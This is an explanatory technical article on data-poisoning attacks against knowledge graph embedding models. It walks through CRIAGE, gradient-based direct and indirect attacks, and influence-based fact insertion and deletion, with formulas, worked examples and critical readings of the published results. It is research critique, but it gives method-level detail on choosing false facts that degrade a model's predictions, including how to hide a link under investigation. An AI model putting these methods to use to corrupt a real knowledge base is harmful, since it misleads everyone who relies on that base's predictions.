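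The estimate for a single insertion can have the same error in a sparse graph like WN18RR, where one new fact adds about a quarter to the direct evidence about an average entity. Pezeshkpour and colleagues partly correct for this. Their estimate considers only the vector of the entity that the target and the new fact share, and it adds the new fact's own curvature to that entity's Hessian before inverting it. In the four-number example, this means dividing the pull of the second 6 by five instead of four, which gives the correct shift of exactly 0.6.

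## How can an attacker search millions of possible false facts for a damaging one?

An influence score gives a quick estimate of one candidate fact's effect, but an attacker has a great many candidates to choose from. The table shows how many there are on one side of a target, such as those that keep Karl as the subject. Each total is the number of entities multiplied by the number of relations, as before, and includes the few candidates that the graph already contains.

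| Graph | Entities | Relations | Candidates per side of a target |
|---|---|---|---|
| WN18RR | 40,559 | 11 | 446,149 |
| WN18 (the older version of WN18RR) | 40,943 | 18 | 736,974 |
| FB15k-237 | 14,505 | 237 | 3,437,685 |
| YAGO3-10 (built largely from Wikipedia) | 123,170 | 37 | 4,557,290 |

The benchmarks are also small. *Data Poisoning Attack against Knowledge Graph Embedding* reports that Freebase has over 30 million entities and 1,345 relations, which would give 40 billion candidates per side. An attacker who can insert two facts instead of one has nearly 6 trillion pairs to consider, even on one side of FB15k-237.

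Two 2019 papers proposed ways to find a damaging fact without retraining the model for every candidate. Pezeshkpour and colleagues search for an ideal vector and then look for a fact that matches it. Zhang and colleagues work out which way an entity's vector should move, then score a sample of candidate facts by how much each would help move it that way.

### CRIAGE: estimating the effect on one vector

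Pezeshkpour and colleagues call their method CRIAGE, for Completion Robustness and Interpretability via Adversarial Graph Edits. In their experiments, the false fact always shares the target's object, so an attack on (Karl, works_with, Joe) would look like (Alice, employs, Joe). Karl's deposit into the clean account shares the target's subject instead. They also derive a formula for that case but leave experiments on it to future work.

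The method relies on how DistMult and ConvE score a fact. Both models combine the subject and relation into one vector, then take its dot product with the object's vector. If $q$ is the combined vector of Karl and works_with, $c$ is the combined vector of Alice and employs, and $o$ is Joe's vector, then the target's score is $q\cdot o$ and the false fact's score is $c\cdot o$.

CRIAGE's main simplification is to assume that only Joe's vector changes. The false fact affects Joe's vector directly, and Pezeshkpour and colleagues argue that its effect on the vectors for Karl and works_with is negligible by comparison. Including that effect would require third derivatives of the loss. If $\Delta$ is the change in Joe's vector, the target's score changes by $q\cdot\Delta$.

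To find $\Delta$, start from the training loss. These models use binary cross-entropy, which gives each fact its own probability of being true, $p=1/(1+e^{-\text{score}})$. The false fact adds $-\log p$ to the loss. With respect to Joe's vector, this term has the gradient $-(1-p)c$ and the second derivative $p(1-p)cc^\top$. Before the insertion, the total gradient for Joe's vector was zero, because training had finished. After retraining it must be zero again, so to first order

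$$0\approx-(1-p)\,c+\big[H_o+p(1-p)\,cc^\top\big]\Delta$$

where $H_o$ is the Hessian of the original loss with respect to Joe's vector alone. Solving for $\Delta$ and multiplying by $q$ gives the estimate:

$$\text{change in target score}\approx(1-p)\;q^\top\big[H_o+p(1-p)\,cc^\top\big]^{-1}c$$

For a 200-dimensional model, $H_o$ has 40,000 entries, compared with 8.7 trillion in the full Hessian of DistMult on FB15k-237. A standard identity, the Sherman–Morrison formula, makes the estimate easier to read:

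$$\text{change in target score}\approx\frac{(1-p)\;q^\top H_o^{-1}c}{1+p(1-p)\;c^\top H_o^{-1}c}$$

The numerator is an influence function restricted to Joe's vector. The denominator reduces the effect to account for the curvature that the new fact adds.

The earlier example used the vectors (1, 2) for Karl, (1, 0.5) for works_with and (2, 1) for Joe, so $q$ is (1, 1) and the target scores 3. Suppose the false fact has $c=(-1,-1)$. It scores −3, which corresponds to a probability of about 0.05. If $H_o$ is diagonal with both entries equal to 4, the formula predicts that the target's score will fall by 0.47. If the training data contained much less evidence about Joe and both entries were 1, the predicted fall would be 1.75.

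The estimate also holds $c$ fixed, but real training would change it. Training can make (Alice, employs, Joe) more plausible by moving Alice's vector as well as Joe's, and the further Alice's vector moves, the less Joe's has to. CRIAGE therefore probably overstates the damage, especially when Alice appears in few other facts. The full influence function accounts for changes in all the vectors at once, including Alice's.

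$H_o$ doesn't always have an inverse. When Bhardwaj and colleagues later ran the published code as a baseline against their own ConvE models, it stopped with an error because the matrix had no inverse. Pezeshkpour and colleagues had said that $H_o$ is positive definite in practice, which would guarantee one.

The derivation assumes that the score is a dot product with the object's vector, so CRIAGE is mainly a method for multiplicative models. ComplEx also fits this form if you stack its real and imaginary parts into one longer vector. TransE's score is a distance instead, so the direction in which a fact moves Joe's vector depends on that vector's current position. Pezeshkpour and colleagues derive a version for TransE, with extra curvature terms, but report no attacks with it.

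### Searching for a vector, then finding a fact

The estimate evaluates one candidate at a time. To avoid evaluating all 4.5 million in YAGO3-10, Pezeshkpour and colleagues treat $c$ as a free vector. Because a vector can change gradually, unlike a fact, they can adjust it by gradient steps to maximize the predicted fall in the target's score.

As stated, though, this problem has no best answer, because doubling the length of $c$ doubles the predicted damage once the false fact's probability is close to zero. A practical search therefore has to stop after some number of steps or limit the vector's length.

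The attacker then has to turn the chosen vector back into a subject and a relation. Pezeshkpour and colleagues train a second network, the inverter, to do this. The original model turns known subject–relation pairs into combined vectors, and the inverter learns to recover each pair from its vector. For DistMult, the inverter has one shared linear layer, followed by separate linear layers for the subject and the relation. For ConvE, it also has a deconvolution layer before these.

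On pairs from the test sets, the inverter identified both the subject and the relation correctly 89.5% (DistMult on WN18) to 98.0% (ConvE on YAGO3-10) of the time. But the test vectors all came from real pairs, and the vector the search finds will hardly ever match one exactly. A high score on this test is therefore weak evidence of how much damage remains when the inverter replaces that vector with a real pair.

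This indirect search may not have been necessary, because CRIAGE's formula can score every candidate without retraining the model. The attacker can invert $H_o$ once per target, and each candidate then takes about as much work as multiplying a vector by a 200 × 200 matrix. For all 4.5 million candidates in YAGO3-10, that is roughly 180 billion multiplications, which a graphics card can do in seconds. An exhaustive search would also guarantee finding the candidate with the largest predicted damage, without any decoding. The case for a shortcut is stronger for a graph as large as Freebase.

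### Does the estimate agree with retraining?

Pezeshkpour and colleagues tested CRIAGE on Nations (14 entities and 56 relations) and Kinship (104 entities and 26 relations), two graphs small enough to retrain on repeatedly. They picked ten random targets and, for each, 200 random facts that shared its object. They added these facts one at a time, retraining the model and recording the actual change in the target's score each time. Then they measured the correlation between the true ranking of the 200 facts and the ranking from each estimate, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

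| Ranking of candidate insertions | Nations | Kinship |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own score for the candidate | 0.03 | −0.09 |
| Influence function without the Hessian | 0.15 | 0.77 |
| CRIAGE | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| Full influence function | 0.99 | 0.99 |

Letting only one vector change barely worsens the results here, while dropping the Hessian ruins the ranking on Nations. The same test with deletions gave nearly identical figures for CRIAGE and both influence functions. These results are far better than those Basu and colleagues or Bae and colleagues got from image classifiers, and they are the most direct support for using influence estimates on knowledge graphs.

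The conditions were very favourable, however. The vectors had only ten dimensions, so each model had fewer than one parameter for every two training facts. The graphs were also dense, with an average entity appearing in about 227 training facts in Nations and 77 in Kinship. Adding one more fact is therefore a small change, as a first-order expansion requires. The averages are about 7 in WN18 and 18 in YAGO3-10, the two graphs that Pezeshkpour and colleagues went on to attack.

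The candidates were also a random sample, whereas an attacker wants the fact with the highest estimate among millions. Picking the maximum tends to favour candidates whose estimates are too high, so the chosen fact is likely to do less damage than estimated. The test didn't involve the vector search or the inverter, since the 200 facts were given in advance.

In Pezeshkpour and colleagues' speed comparison, the time to find one attack with the full influence function grew with the square of the number of entities, and the method ran out of memory above ten dimensions, while CRIAGE's time hardly changed. But they computed the complete Hessian, which estimators such as LiSSA avoid. Bhardwaj and colleagues later used one of these estimators to run influence functions on FB15k-237 at 200 dimensions.

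In *Unifying Post-hoc Explanations of Knowledge Graph Completions*, Lonardi, Badreddine and colleagues (2025) tested CRIAGE at a more realistic scale, although only for deletion. For each of 50 test facts from FB15k-237 that ComplEx had ranked first, they removed the training fact that CRIAGE rated most influential. After retraining, 96% of the targets still ranked first, compared with 80% when Zhang and colleagues' method chose the facts to remove. CRIAGE may be weak partly because it only considers facts with the same object as the target, which excludes other facts about the subject.

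### What CRIAGE's insertions did

Pezeshkpour and colleagues tested the attacks on WN18 and YAGO3-10, with 5,000 test facts each. They compared CRIAGE with two baselines. The first inserts a random false fact about the target's object. The second, called the opposite attack, feeds $-q$ directly into the inverter, on the theory that the most harmful fact is the one least like the target.

Researchers also tried using CRIAGE to raise the score of a rival answer. The attacker finds the false answer that the model ranks just below the target, then inserts a fact chosen to increase that answer's score. A combined version uses whichever of the two attacks has the larger predicted effect.

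The clearest results come from 100 targets in each graph that the model had ranked first by the narrowest margins. Hits@1 was 100 before the attack. Afterwards it was:

| Inserted fact | YAGO3-10, DistMult | YAGO3-10, ConvE | WN18, DistMult | WN18, ConvE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 87.6 | 83.0 | 90.4 | 89.7 |
| Opposite | 84.1 | 81.9 | 91.0 | 88.1 |
| CRIAGE, lowering the target | 58.0 | 61.5 | 81.2 | 87.6 |
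| CRIAGE, raising a rival | 50.5 | 57.4 | 74.5 | 79.5 |
| CRIAGE, larger predicted effect | 49.3 | 54.8 | 72.7 | 78.4 |

On YAGO3-10, the choice of fact clearly matters. DistMult loses 12.4 points after a random insertion and 42 after CRIAGE's. The opposite attack uses the same inverter but does little better than a random insertion, so most of CRIAGE's advantage must come from its estimate. But on WN18 with ConvE, directly lowering the target's score beats inserting a random fact by only about two points.

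Raising a false answer's score worked better than lowering the true target's in all four columns. Pezeshkpour and colleagues argue that a true target has other facts supporting it and a false answer has none, so the false answer's score is easier to change.

These targets were the easiest to dislodge. Across the whole YAGO3-10 test set, CRIAGE lowered DistMult's Hits@1 from 37.0 to 29.1, or to 26.9 with the combined version, while random facts lowered it to 34.9. The paper's introduction gives falls of up to 50.7% on YAGO3-10 and 27.3% on WN18 without mentioning that both figures come from the narrow-margin targets.

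Pezeshkpour and colleagues also conclude that models of YAGO3-10 are more robust than models of WN18, but the comparison depends on whether losses are measured in points or as a share of the original score. Over the full test sets, the combined attack lowered DistMult's score by 10.1 points from 37.0 on YAGO3-10 and by 15.2 points from 93.1 on WN18. DistMult therefore lost 27% of its originally correct answers on YAGO3-10 and 16% on WN18, and the narrow-margin results show the same pattern. The larger relative loss on YAGO3-10 is a little surprising, since WN18 is the sparser graph and a single insertion should have more effect there. A likely reason is that WN18's leaked inverse facts give many targets strong support, which a single false fact has to overcome.

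The facts that CRIAGE selects are often absurd. Against the prediction that the footballer Quincy Promes was born in Amsterdam, it selected (Gmina Krzeszyce, hasGender, Amsterdam), which gives a Polish district a Dutch city as its gender. Against a predicted flight connection to Boulia Airport, it selected the claim that a man named Osman Özköylü is a politician of the airport. Pezeshkpour and colleagues observe that most of these insertions are attempts to change the object's type by giving it a relation that belongs to another type of entity. A model that represents an airport more like a country should give a lower score to a flight there, but even a crude type check would catch many of these insertions. Lonardi and colleagues suggest choosing additions from facts to which a generative model of the graph assigns high probability, though they present this as a way of explaining predictions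 and don't test it as an attack.

### The direct attack: choosing a direction first

Zhang and colleagues' direct attack needs neither a Hessian nor an inverter. It works on one of the target's entities, say Karl, and the attacker begins by asking which small change to Karl's vector would lower the target's score fastest. That is a step against the gradient:

$$\varepsilon^*=-\eta\,\frac{\partial f(\text{Karl},\text{works\_with},\text{Joe})}{\partial\,\text{Karl}}$$

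where $\eta$ is the size of the step. In DistMult the gradient is works_with multiplied position by position with Joe, which gives (2, 0.5). With a step size of 0.2, the desired shift is (−0.4, −0.1). It would take Karl from (1, 2) to (0.6, 1.9) and lower the target's score from 3 to 2.15.

The attacker can't move Karl by hand, so the next step is to look for facts that would make training move him that way. Each candidate $(\text{Karl},r',o')$ gets the score

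$$\lambda_2\,f(\text{Karl}+\varepsilon^*,r',o')-\lambda_3\,f(\text{Karl},r',o')$$

A good candidate would be much more plausible if Karl were already at the shifted position. Training raises the scores of stored facts, so inserting such a fact pushes Karl toward that position. The attacker scores the candidates and inserts the top few. The three facts below have invented vectors, and both weights are 1.

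| Candidate | Relation × object | Score now | Score after the shift | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (Karl, born_in, Country_K) | (−3, 1) | −1 | 0.1 | 1.1 |
| (Karl, deposits, Acc_clean) | (−1, 1) | 1 | 1.3 | 0.3 |
| (Karl, owns, Acc_joe) | (1, 2) | 5 | 4.4 | −0.6 |

The attacker would choose the claim about Karl's birthplace. The fact about Joe's account would backfire, because it fits Karl better where he is.

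This is closely related to an influence score, although Zhang and colleagues present it as a separate idea. With equal weights and DistMult, Karl's current vector cancels out of the difference, leaving a dot product that is highest for the facts whose relation and object most oppose those of the target. CRIAGE's numerator serves the same purpose for the object's side, but also includes the Hessian and the factor $1-p$. The direct attack therefore ignores how strongly Karl's other facts constrain his vector, and on Nations that omission reduced the correlation with retraining from 0.99 to 0.15. The advantage of the direct attack is that it works on any model whose score has a gradient, including TransE.

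To save time, Zhang and colleagues score only a random sample of the candidates, whose size they don't report. Bhardwaj and colleagues, who also later used this attack as a baseline, tried samples of 20% and 5%, and the resulting MRR never differed by more than 0.05. This may be because a 5% sample has a better than 99% chance of containing at least one of the hundred highest-scoring candidates, so sampling loses little unless one candidate scores far higher than all the others. With sampling, Zhang and colleagues needed 3.4 seconds per target on a laptop with 4 GB of memory.

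### The indirect attack: working through a neighbour

A defender checking the prediction about Karl and Joe would probably start with the facts that mention one of them. The indirect attack avoids those and inserts facts about an entity some steps away, which Zhang and colleagues call a proxy. If Karl owns an account, the attacker can insert facts about the account. Training on them changes the account's vector, which in turn changes Karl's vector because the existing fact that Karl owns the account links the two. The number of facts a defender would have to inspect grows exponentially with the distance, and even a defender who found the false ones couldn't easily tell which prediction they were meant to affect.

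The attacker starts with the shift wanted for Karl and calculates which change of a fixed size in the neighbouring entity's vector would most favour that shift. In DistMult, this change points along Karl's shift multiplied by the connecting relation. If owns were (1, −2) and Karl's shift were (−0.4, −0.1), the attacker would want to change the account's vector along (−0.4, 0.2). The attacker repeats the calculation along the path to the proxy, then scores candidate facts about the proxy as in the direct attack.

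An entity with many facts is hard to move and can block the path, so Zhang and colleagues subtract a penalty based on the average and maximum number of facts per entity along the path. Their experiments don't really test this penalty, because they only used proxies one step from the target's entity. At that distance, the only entity moved through a neighbour is Karl, who has the same number of facts whichever path the attacker takes.

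Zhang and colleagues attacked 100 random test facts in each of FB15k and WN18, the older benchmarks with leaked inverse facts. They used TransE, TransR and RESCAL, all with 50-dimensional vectors. TransR projects the entities into a separate space for each relation. RESCAL represents each relation as a full matrix, and DistMult is a simplified version of it. The direct attack inserted 8 facts per target in FB15k and 6 in WN18, while the indirect attack inserted 60 and 20. The table gives the targets' MRR, with equal numbers of random insertions for comparison.

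| Graph and model | Before attack | Random, direct | Direct attack | Random, indirect | Indirect attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FB15k, TransE | 0.26 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.23 |
| FB15k, TransR | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.21 | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| FB15k, RESCAL | 0.19 | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.19 | 0.17 |
| WN18, TransE | 0.39 | 0.30 | 0.21 | 0.42 | 0.32 |
| WN18, TransR | 0.44 | 0.41 | 0.22 | 0.40 | 0.34 |
| WN18, RESCAL | 0.41 | 0.44 | 0.30 | 0.41 | 0.39 |

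The direct attack works on WN18. It leaves MRR between 0.09 and 0.19 lower than random facts do, and for TransR it halves the original MRR. On FB15k, it is unclear whether it had any effect. The largest gap between chosen and random facts there is 0.03, and random insertions alone raised MRR by that much in two of the WN18 experiments. Zhang and colleagues nevertheless say the targets on both datasets "significantly degrade". The indirect attack beat random facts in all six rows of results, which suggests a real effect, but the margin was 0.03 or less in four of them.

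They attribute the difference between the datasets to FB15k's greater density. When they increased the budget against TransE on WN18, extra insertions helped less and less, and they suggest that this is because the most useful facts run out. The method may also contribute, because it scores every candidate separately and can pick several that push in the same direction.

Zhang and colleagues describe the direct attack's budgets as low enough to make it unnoticeable. That is hard to accept for WN18, where an average entity appears in about seven training facts, so six false ones would nearly double that number. The indirect attack adds no false facts about Karl or Joe, but on WN18 it needs 20 false facts per target and does less damage.

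## What happens when an influential fact is copied with one entity changed?

CRIAGE and the direct attack both search for a damaging false fact among the millions an attacker could write. Bhardwaj and colleagues avoid that search by starting from the true fact in the graph that most supports the target and inserting a copy of it with one entity changed.

### The attack step by step

The attacker has the victim's trained model and does the following:

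1. Collect the target's neighbourhood, meaning every training fact that contains the target's subject or object in either position.
2. Compute an influence score for each of these facts and take the highest. This is the fact whose removal should hurt the target most.
3. Keep the relation of that fact and the entity it shares with the target. Replace its other entity with the least similar entity in the graph, which is the one with the lowest cosine for a multiplicative model and the one farthest away for TransE.
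4. Insert the result and let the victim train a new model.

Step 2 can use any of seven scores: the three forms of feature similarity, the three of gradient similarity, or the influence function. Step 3 takes little computation because, on FB15k-237, it compares one entity with 14,504 others instead of going through 3.4 million candidate facts.

Bhardwaj illustrates the attack with Karl. The fact that most supports (Karl, works_with, Joe) is Karl's deposit into Joe's account, and the attacker copies it with a clean account in place of Joe's. To follow the arithmetic in DistMult, keep the earlier vectors for the people and for works_with, and let deposits be (1, 2), Joe's account (1.5, 0.25) and the clean account (−1, 0.5). The target's feature vector is (2, 1). With feature distance as the influence score, part of the neighbourhood looks like this:

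| Training fact | Feature vector | Distance score |
|---|---|---|
| (Karl, deposits, Acc_joe) | (1.5, 1) | −0.5 |
| (Karl, works_with, Dana) | (2, 2) | −1 |
| (Acc_joe, owned_by, Joe) | (3, 2) | −1.41 |
| (Karl, lives_in, Country_K) | (1, 8) | −7.07 |

The deposit is the most influential fact. It shares Karl with the target, so the attacker keeps Karl and deposits and replaces Acc_joe. Acc_clean has the lowest cosine with Acc_joe, at −0.81, compared with −0.58 for Country_K, 0.40 for Alice and 0.81 for Dana, so the attacker inserts (Karl, deposits, Acc_clean).

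The procedure doesn't check the type of the replacement entity, so it is a little lucky that it chose a bank account here. Without Acc_clean in the graph, it would have chosen a country, and the inserted fact would have been that Karl deposited his money in a country. In a graph with tens of thousands of entities, the one least similar to a bank account may well be of an unrelated type, such as a species of fish.

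### Does weakening the original weaken the target?

Bhardwaj and colleagues expect the copy to reduce the original fact's influence, because the two facts have the same subject and relation but different objects. The reduced influence should lower the target's score.

The first half of the argument holds for the paper's softmax loss. The copy makes Acc_clean a correct answer to where Karl deposits money. Training on it raises the score of Acc_clean and lowers the scores of the other answers, most of all those the model currently rates highest, which would include Acc_joe in a well-trained model. Before the insertion, the model could give Acc_joe nearly all the probability. With both facts in the graph, their combined loss is smallest when each account gets half.

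The original fact's influence score doesn't establish that inserting the altered copy will harm the target. Under the sign rule, an insertion harms the target if the inserted fact's own influence score is strongly negative. The attacker calculates only the original's score, and uses it to choose which fact to copy.

The example shows how this can go wrong. Suppose that one training step on the copy moves only Karl's vector, and that Acc_joe is the only rival answer. The step pushes Karl's vector in the direction (−2.5, 0.5), which is the deposits vector multiplied by the difference between the two account vectors. Adding a tenth of that moves Karl's vector from (1, 2) to (0.75, 2.05). The last row of the table repeats the calculation with a different vector for works_with. The attacker would still choose the same fact to copy and the same replacement, because the deposit is still the closest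 fact to the target.

| Fact | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|
| Copy: (Karl, deposits, Acc_clean) | 1 | 1.3 |
| Original: (Karl, deposits, Acc_joe) | 2.5 | 2.15 |
| Target, if works_with is (1, 0.5) | 3 | 2.53 |
| Target, if works_with is (0.1, 2) | 4.2 | 4.25 |

The copy weakens the original in both cases. The target falls in the first and rises slightly in the second.

For multiplicative models there is a better argument for choosing a dissimilar entity. If the replacement's vector pointed in exactly the opposite direction to the original's, the copy would pull Karl's vector in the opposite direction too, so a fact that supported the target through Karl's vector would become one that opposed it. But this requires the cosine between the original's and replacement's vectors to be close to −1. At −0.81, as here, the outcome already depends on which dimensions matter to the target,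 and in a 200-dimensional model the least similar entity is probably much further from an exact opposite. The argument doesn't apply to TransE, where a fact pulls Karl's vector toward a particular point in space.

An attacker could easily check the estimated influence of the altered copy. Computing the vector $H^{-1}g(z)$ for a target takes a lot of compute, but once that is done, scoring one more fact takes a gradient and a dot product. The attacker could score the copy made with every possible replacement and insert the one with the most negative score. Bhardwaj and colleagues didn't try this, so their insertion results are a weak test of how much influence scores can help an attacker who adds facts. Bhardwaj's thesis acknowledges that the substitution is a heuristic that may not produce the most effective additions, and its list of contributions presents the attribution attacks only as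 a way to choose deletions.

### The results on WN18RR

For each multiplicative model, Bhardwaj and colleagues randomly chose 100 targets from the test facts that the clean model had ranked first. TransE had only 15 such facts, so they used all of them. They allowed one edit per target, applied the edits to the graph and trained a new model with the same settings. Inserting 100 facts adds only about 0.1% to the training data. *Adversarial Explanations for Knowledge Graph Embeddings* later proposed a revised protocol, citing problems in interpreting attack quality under this one.

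The table gives the targets' MRR after the attack for the three multiplicative models. Their MRR was 1.00 in every case before the attack. "Random neighbour" means adding or removing a random fact in the target's neighbourhood.

| Choice of fact | Insertion: DistMult | ComplEx | ConvE | Deletion: DistMult | ComplEx | ConvE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random neighbour | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.87 | 0.85 | 0.82 |
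| Direct attack | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.71 |
| CRIAGE | 0.98 | – | error | 0.73 | – | error |
| Feature dot product | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Feature distance | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.98 | 0.25 | 0.29 | 0.88 |
| Feature cosine | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.99 | 0.25 | 0.29 | 0.87 |
| Gradient dot product | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.92 | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.25 |
| Gradient distance | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.17 |
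| Gradient cosine | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.91 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| Influence function | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.22 |

Here, adding the most effective copies lowers MRR to 0.89 for DistMult, 0.86 for ComplEx and 0.88 for ConvE, while adding random facts barely changes it. An attacker who may add only one fact does better this way than with either of the 2019 methods.

The 2019 methods did little better than inserting random facts. Bhardwaj and colleagues attribute the direct attack's weakness to its random sampling of candidates, but the sample size made little difference in their own trials. A smaller budget is a more plausible reason, since the direct attack's original experiments on WN18 inserted six facts per target. CRIAGE was handicapped because its formula assumes binary cross-entropy, while these models used the softmax loss. Bhardwaj and colleagues also trained a DistMult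 model with binary cross-entropy, but they report only deletions for it. Feature cosine beat CRIAGE by even more in those deletions, lowering MRR to 0.12 compared with CRIAGE's 0.67.

Most of the falls in rank after insertion were also small, which the MRR figures don't make obvious. In DistMult, the copies chosen by feature distance left the answer in first place in 78% of the rankings. The average was 0.89, so the other 22% must have had a mean reciprocal rank of about 0.5. An answer that isn't first can score at most 0.5, so nearly all of them must have fallen to second place. The same arithmetic gives about 0.48 for the best attacks on ComplEx and ConvE. An investigator who looked at the first ten names on Karl's list would almost certainly still see Joe.

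### Why deleting the original does far more damage

Deleting the most influential fact lowered mean reciprocal rank (MRR) to 0.25 for DistMult, 0.28 for ComplEx and 0.17 for ConvE. The predictions that lost first place fell a long way. In DistMult with feature cosine, their MRR was about 0.11.

To first order, deleting a fact and inserting a second copy of it have equal and opposite effects, so the difference must come largely from which facts the attacker removes and adds. Examples in Bhardwaj's thesis help explain it. For ComplEx on WN18RR, the thesis lists the target whose rank changed most after deletion under each of the seven scores. In all seven cases, the deleted fact was the target with its subject and object swapped. One target was (departed, derivationally_related_form, snuff it), which links a noun for a dead person to a verb for dying. When the attacker used the influence function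 to choose a deletion, it removed (snuff it, derivationally_related_form, departed), and the target fell by nearly 40,000 places in a graph of 40,559 entities.

WN18RR was supposed to be free of leaked inverse facts, but its relation derivationally_related_form is symmetric, so the reverse of a test fact can still be in the training data. DistMult gives a fact and its reverse exactly the same score, so training on the reverse is as good as training on the test fact itself, and deleting the reverse takes that answer out of the training data.

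This probably explains why such crude scores worked so well. In DistMult, a fact and its reverse also have identical feature vectors, so their distance is 0 and their cosine is 1, the best possible values. ComplEx comes close to this for a symmetric relation, because it can learn a relation vector with almost no imaginary part. ConvE processes the subject through a neural network and the object separately, so the feature vectors of a fact and its reverse needn't be similar. In ConvE, deletions chosen by feature distance or cosine did less damage than random ones, while those chosen by gradient similarity did a great deal. Bhardwaj and colleagues attribute ConvE's resistance to feature similarity to its deeper architecture, which is compatible with this explanation.

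Deleting the reverse of a target fact doesn't always change the target's rank. Among the targets whose rank stayed the same, Bhardwaj lists one linking the verb "love" to the noun "passion", even though gradient cosine chose its reverse for deletion. WordNet has separate entities for several senses of each word and links them to one another, so plenty of other evidence for the target remained.

An attacker who can only insert facts can't remove the reverse fact, but can copy it with "departed" replaced by an unrelated word X, giving (snuff it, derivationally_related_form, X). DistMult ignores the order of subject and object, so it also gives a high score to (X, derivationally_related_form, snuff it), and X competes with "departed" as the subject of the target fact. The filter wouldn't remove X, since the graph contains only the reversed statement. X might then push the target into second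 place in one of its two rankings, but the target probably wouldn't fall much further, because the reverse fact that most strongly supports it would still be in the graph.

This explanation matches the observed pattern of small falls, but it is inferred from a handful of examples. If it is right, part of the attack's success on WN18RR comes from accidentally promoting a rival answer rather than from weakening the original fact.

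The best-known number from this work also seems to come from deletion. According to the abstract, the attacks "improve the MRR degradation" by up to 62% over the baselines, but it doesn't specify which comparison this refers to, and the figure isn't in any of the results tables. The closest match is deletion against DistMult on WN18RR, where feature similarity lowered MRR by 75% and random neighbouring deletions lowered it by 13%, a difference of 62 percentage points. This match isn't certain, because the same subtraction gives 65 points for ConvE. For insertion, the largest advantage over random facts on WN18RR is about 11 points, so the 62% is not a suitable measure of what adding false facts can do.

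Bhardwaj and colleagues also compared their deletions with Gradient Rollback's, but a software error affected those figures, which Bhardwaj corrects in the thesis. The corrections were fairly small. They changed the MRR after Gradient Rollback's deletions from 0.95 to 0.92 for DistMult and from 0.93 to 0.86 for ComplEx. Gradient Rollback still did no better than removing a random neighbour for the three multiplicative models.

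### TransE, where random facts did as well

On TransE the careful choice of a fact to copy brought no benefit:

| Choice of fact | MRR after insertion | MRR after deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Random neighbour | 0.76 | 0.82 |
| Random fact anywhere in the graph | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| Direct attack | 0.81 | 0.54 |
| Feature dot product | 0.95 | 0.77 |
| Feature distance | 0.87 | 0.62 |
| Feature cosine | 0.87 | 0.56 |
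| Gradient dot product | 0.80 | 0.71 |
| Gradient distance | 0.89 | 0.72 |
| Gradient cosine | 0.80 | 0.71 |
| Influence function | 0.77 | 0.71 |

Every influence score beat random choice when the attacker deleted facts, but none did when the attacker added them. Bhardwaj and colleagues suspect hierarchical relations explain the failure of additions. The targets that TransE ranked first mostly had relations such as has_part, and in 13 of 15 cases feature cosine picked an influential fact with the same relation as the target.

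Suppose the target is (Netherlands, has_part, Amsterdam), and its main support is (Europe, has_part, Netherlands). Deleting the support detaches the Netherlands from the level above it. Copying the support with a different subject, such as (sonata, has_part, Netherlands), produces an absurd fact that still places the Netherlands one level below something. Bhardwaj and colleagues argue that TransE can use this preserved hierarchy to score the target correctly. This is plausible because TransE fits the new fact if the vectors for sonata and has_part add up to roughly the vector for the Netherlands, and training can achieve much of that by moving the vector for sonata, which is unrelated to the target.

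This explains why the copies might be harmless, but not why random facts did so much damage. A random insertion in the neighbourhood lowered MRR by 0.24 for TransE and by 0.03 or less for the multiplicative models. Perhaps a random fact usually has a different relation from the target's and so disturbs the hierarchy more, but Bhardwaj and colleagues didn't test that.

The TransE figures come from only 15 targets, so neither explanation deserves much weight. Each target has two rankings, one for its subject and one for its object, for a total of 30. Of these, 17 were still in first place after random insertions and 20 after the influence function's insertions. The MRRs of 0.76 and 0.77 differ by less than the change one ranking would cause by falling from first to second. The result for feature cosine is harder to attribute to chance, since it left 25 rankings in first place. But TransE put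 the right answer first only 2% of the time on WN18RR, so an attacker would have little reason to poison it.

### Cost, and whether the Hessian was worth it

Bhardwaj and colleagues measured how long each method took to find the influential facts for all 100 DistMult targets. These times don't include the comparison of entity vectors in step 3, which an insertion also requires.

| Method | WN18RR (seconds) | FB15k-237 (seconds) |
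|---|---|---|
| Random neighbour | 0.02 | 0.06 |
| Feature distance | 0.06 | 0.07 |
| Feature cosine | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Feature dot product | 0.29 | 0.34 |
| CRIAGE | 2.2 | 75 |
| Gradient dot product | 7.4 | 109 |
| Gradient distance | 8.1 | 121 |
| Gradient cosine | 9.5 | 141 |
| Gradient Rollback | 30 | 174 |
| Influence function | 4,752 | 4,750 |

On WN18RR, the influence function took about 650 times as long as the gradient dot product and over 80,000 times as long as feature distance. Nearly all of that time went into estimating $H^{-1}g(z)$, which needs roughly one pass through the training data for each target. The gradient methods slow down on FB15k-237 because its targets have more neighbours and the software computes each neighbour's gradient separately. The software processes all of a neighbourhood's feature vectors in one batch.

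Bhardwaj reports that the influence function's running time varied widely between models. It took 1,305 seconds for ComplEx and 12,513 for ConvE on WN18RR, and 5,894 and 17,433 on FB15k-237. Bhardwaj has no firm explanation for why DistMult took the same time on both graphs, but suggests the estimator's settings may be the reason. The experiments ran on a shared cluster with three kinds of graphics card, so the timings are best treated as orders of magnitude.

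The extra computing time hardly matters to somebody like Karl, who has one target, because the influence function needs about 48 seconds for one target on a DistMult model. Saving that time is more useful to researchers who test hundreds of targets, or to an attacker facing a graph thousands of times larger.

The influence function's additional computation made almost no difference on the three multiplicative models, DistMult, ComplEx and ConvE. Its insertions gave results within 0.01 of the gradient dot product's on all three, and gradient distance did at least as well as both. Feature distance, which uses no gradients, matched them on DistMult and ComplEx, so using gradients helped only on ConvE. In the small-graph test by Pezeshkpour and colleagues, by contrast, leaving out the Hessian reduced the correlation with retraining from 0.99 to 0.15 on Nations.

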